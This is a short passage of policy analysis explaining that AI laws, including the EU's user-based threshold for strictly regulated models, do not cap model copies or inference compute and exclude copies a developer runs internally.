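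None of these laws caps the number of copies or the inference compute a company may use. But under EU law, the Commission can consider the number of users when deciding whether a model belongs in the most strictly regulated group, and it presumes a large impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. As with the thresholds for chemical stocks, reaching that number can bring new duties but doesn't stop the company from adding users. The threshold also excludes copies a developer runs for its own work, so a company could go from 300 internal agents to 30,000 without reaching it.
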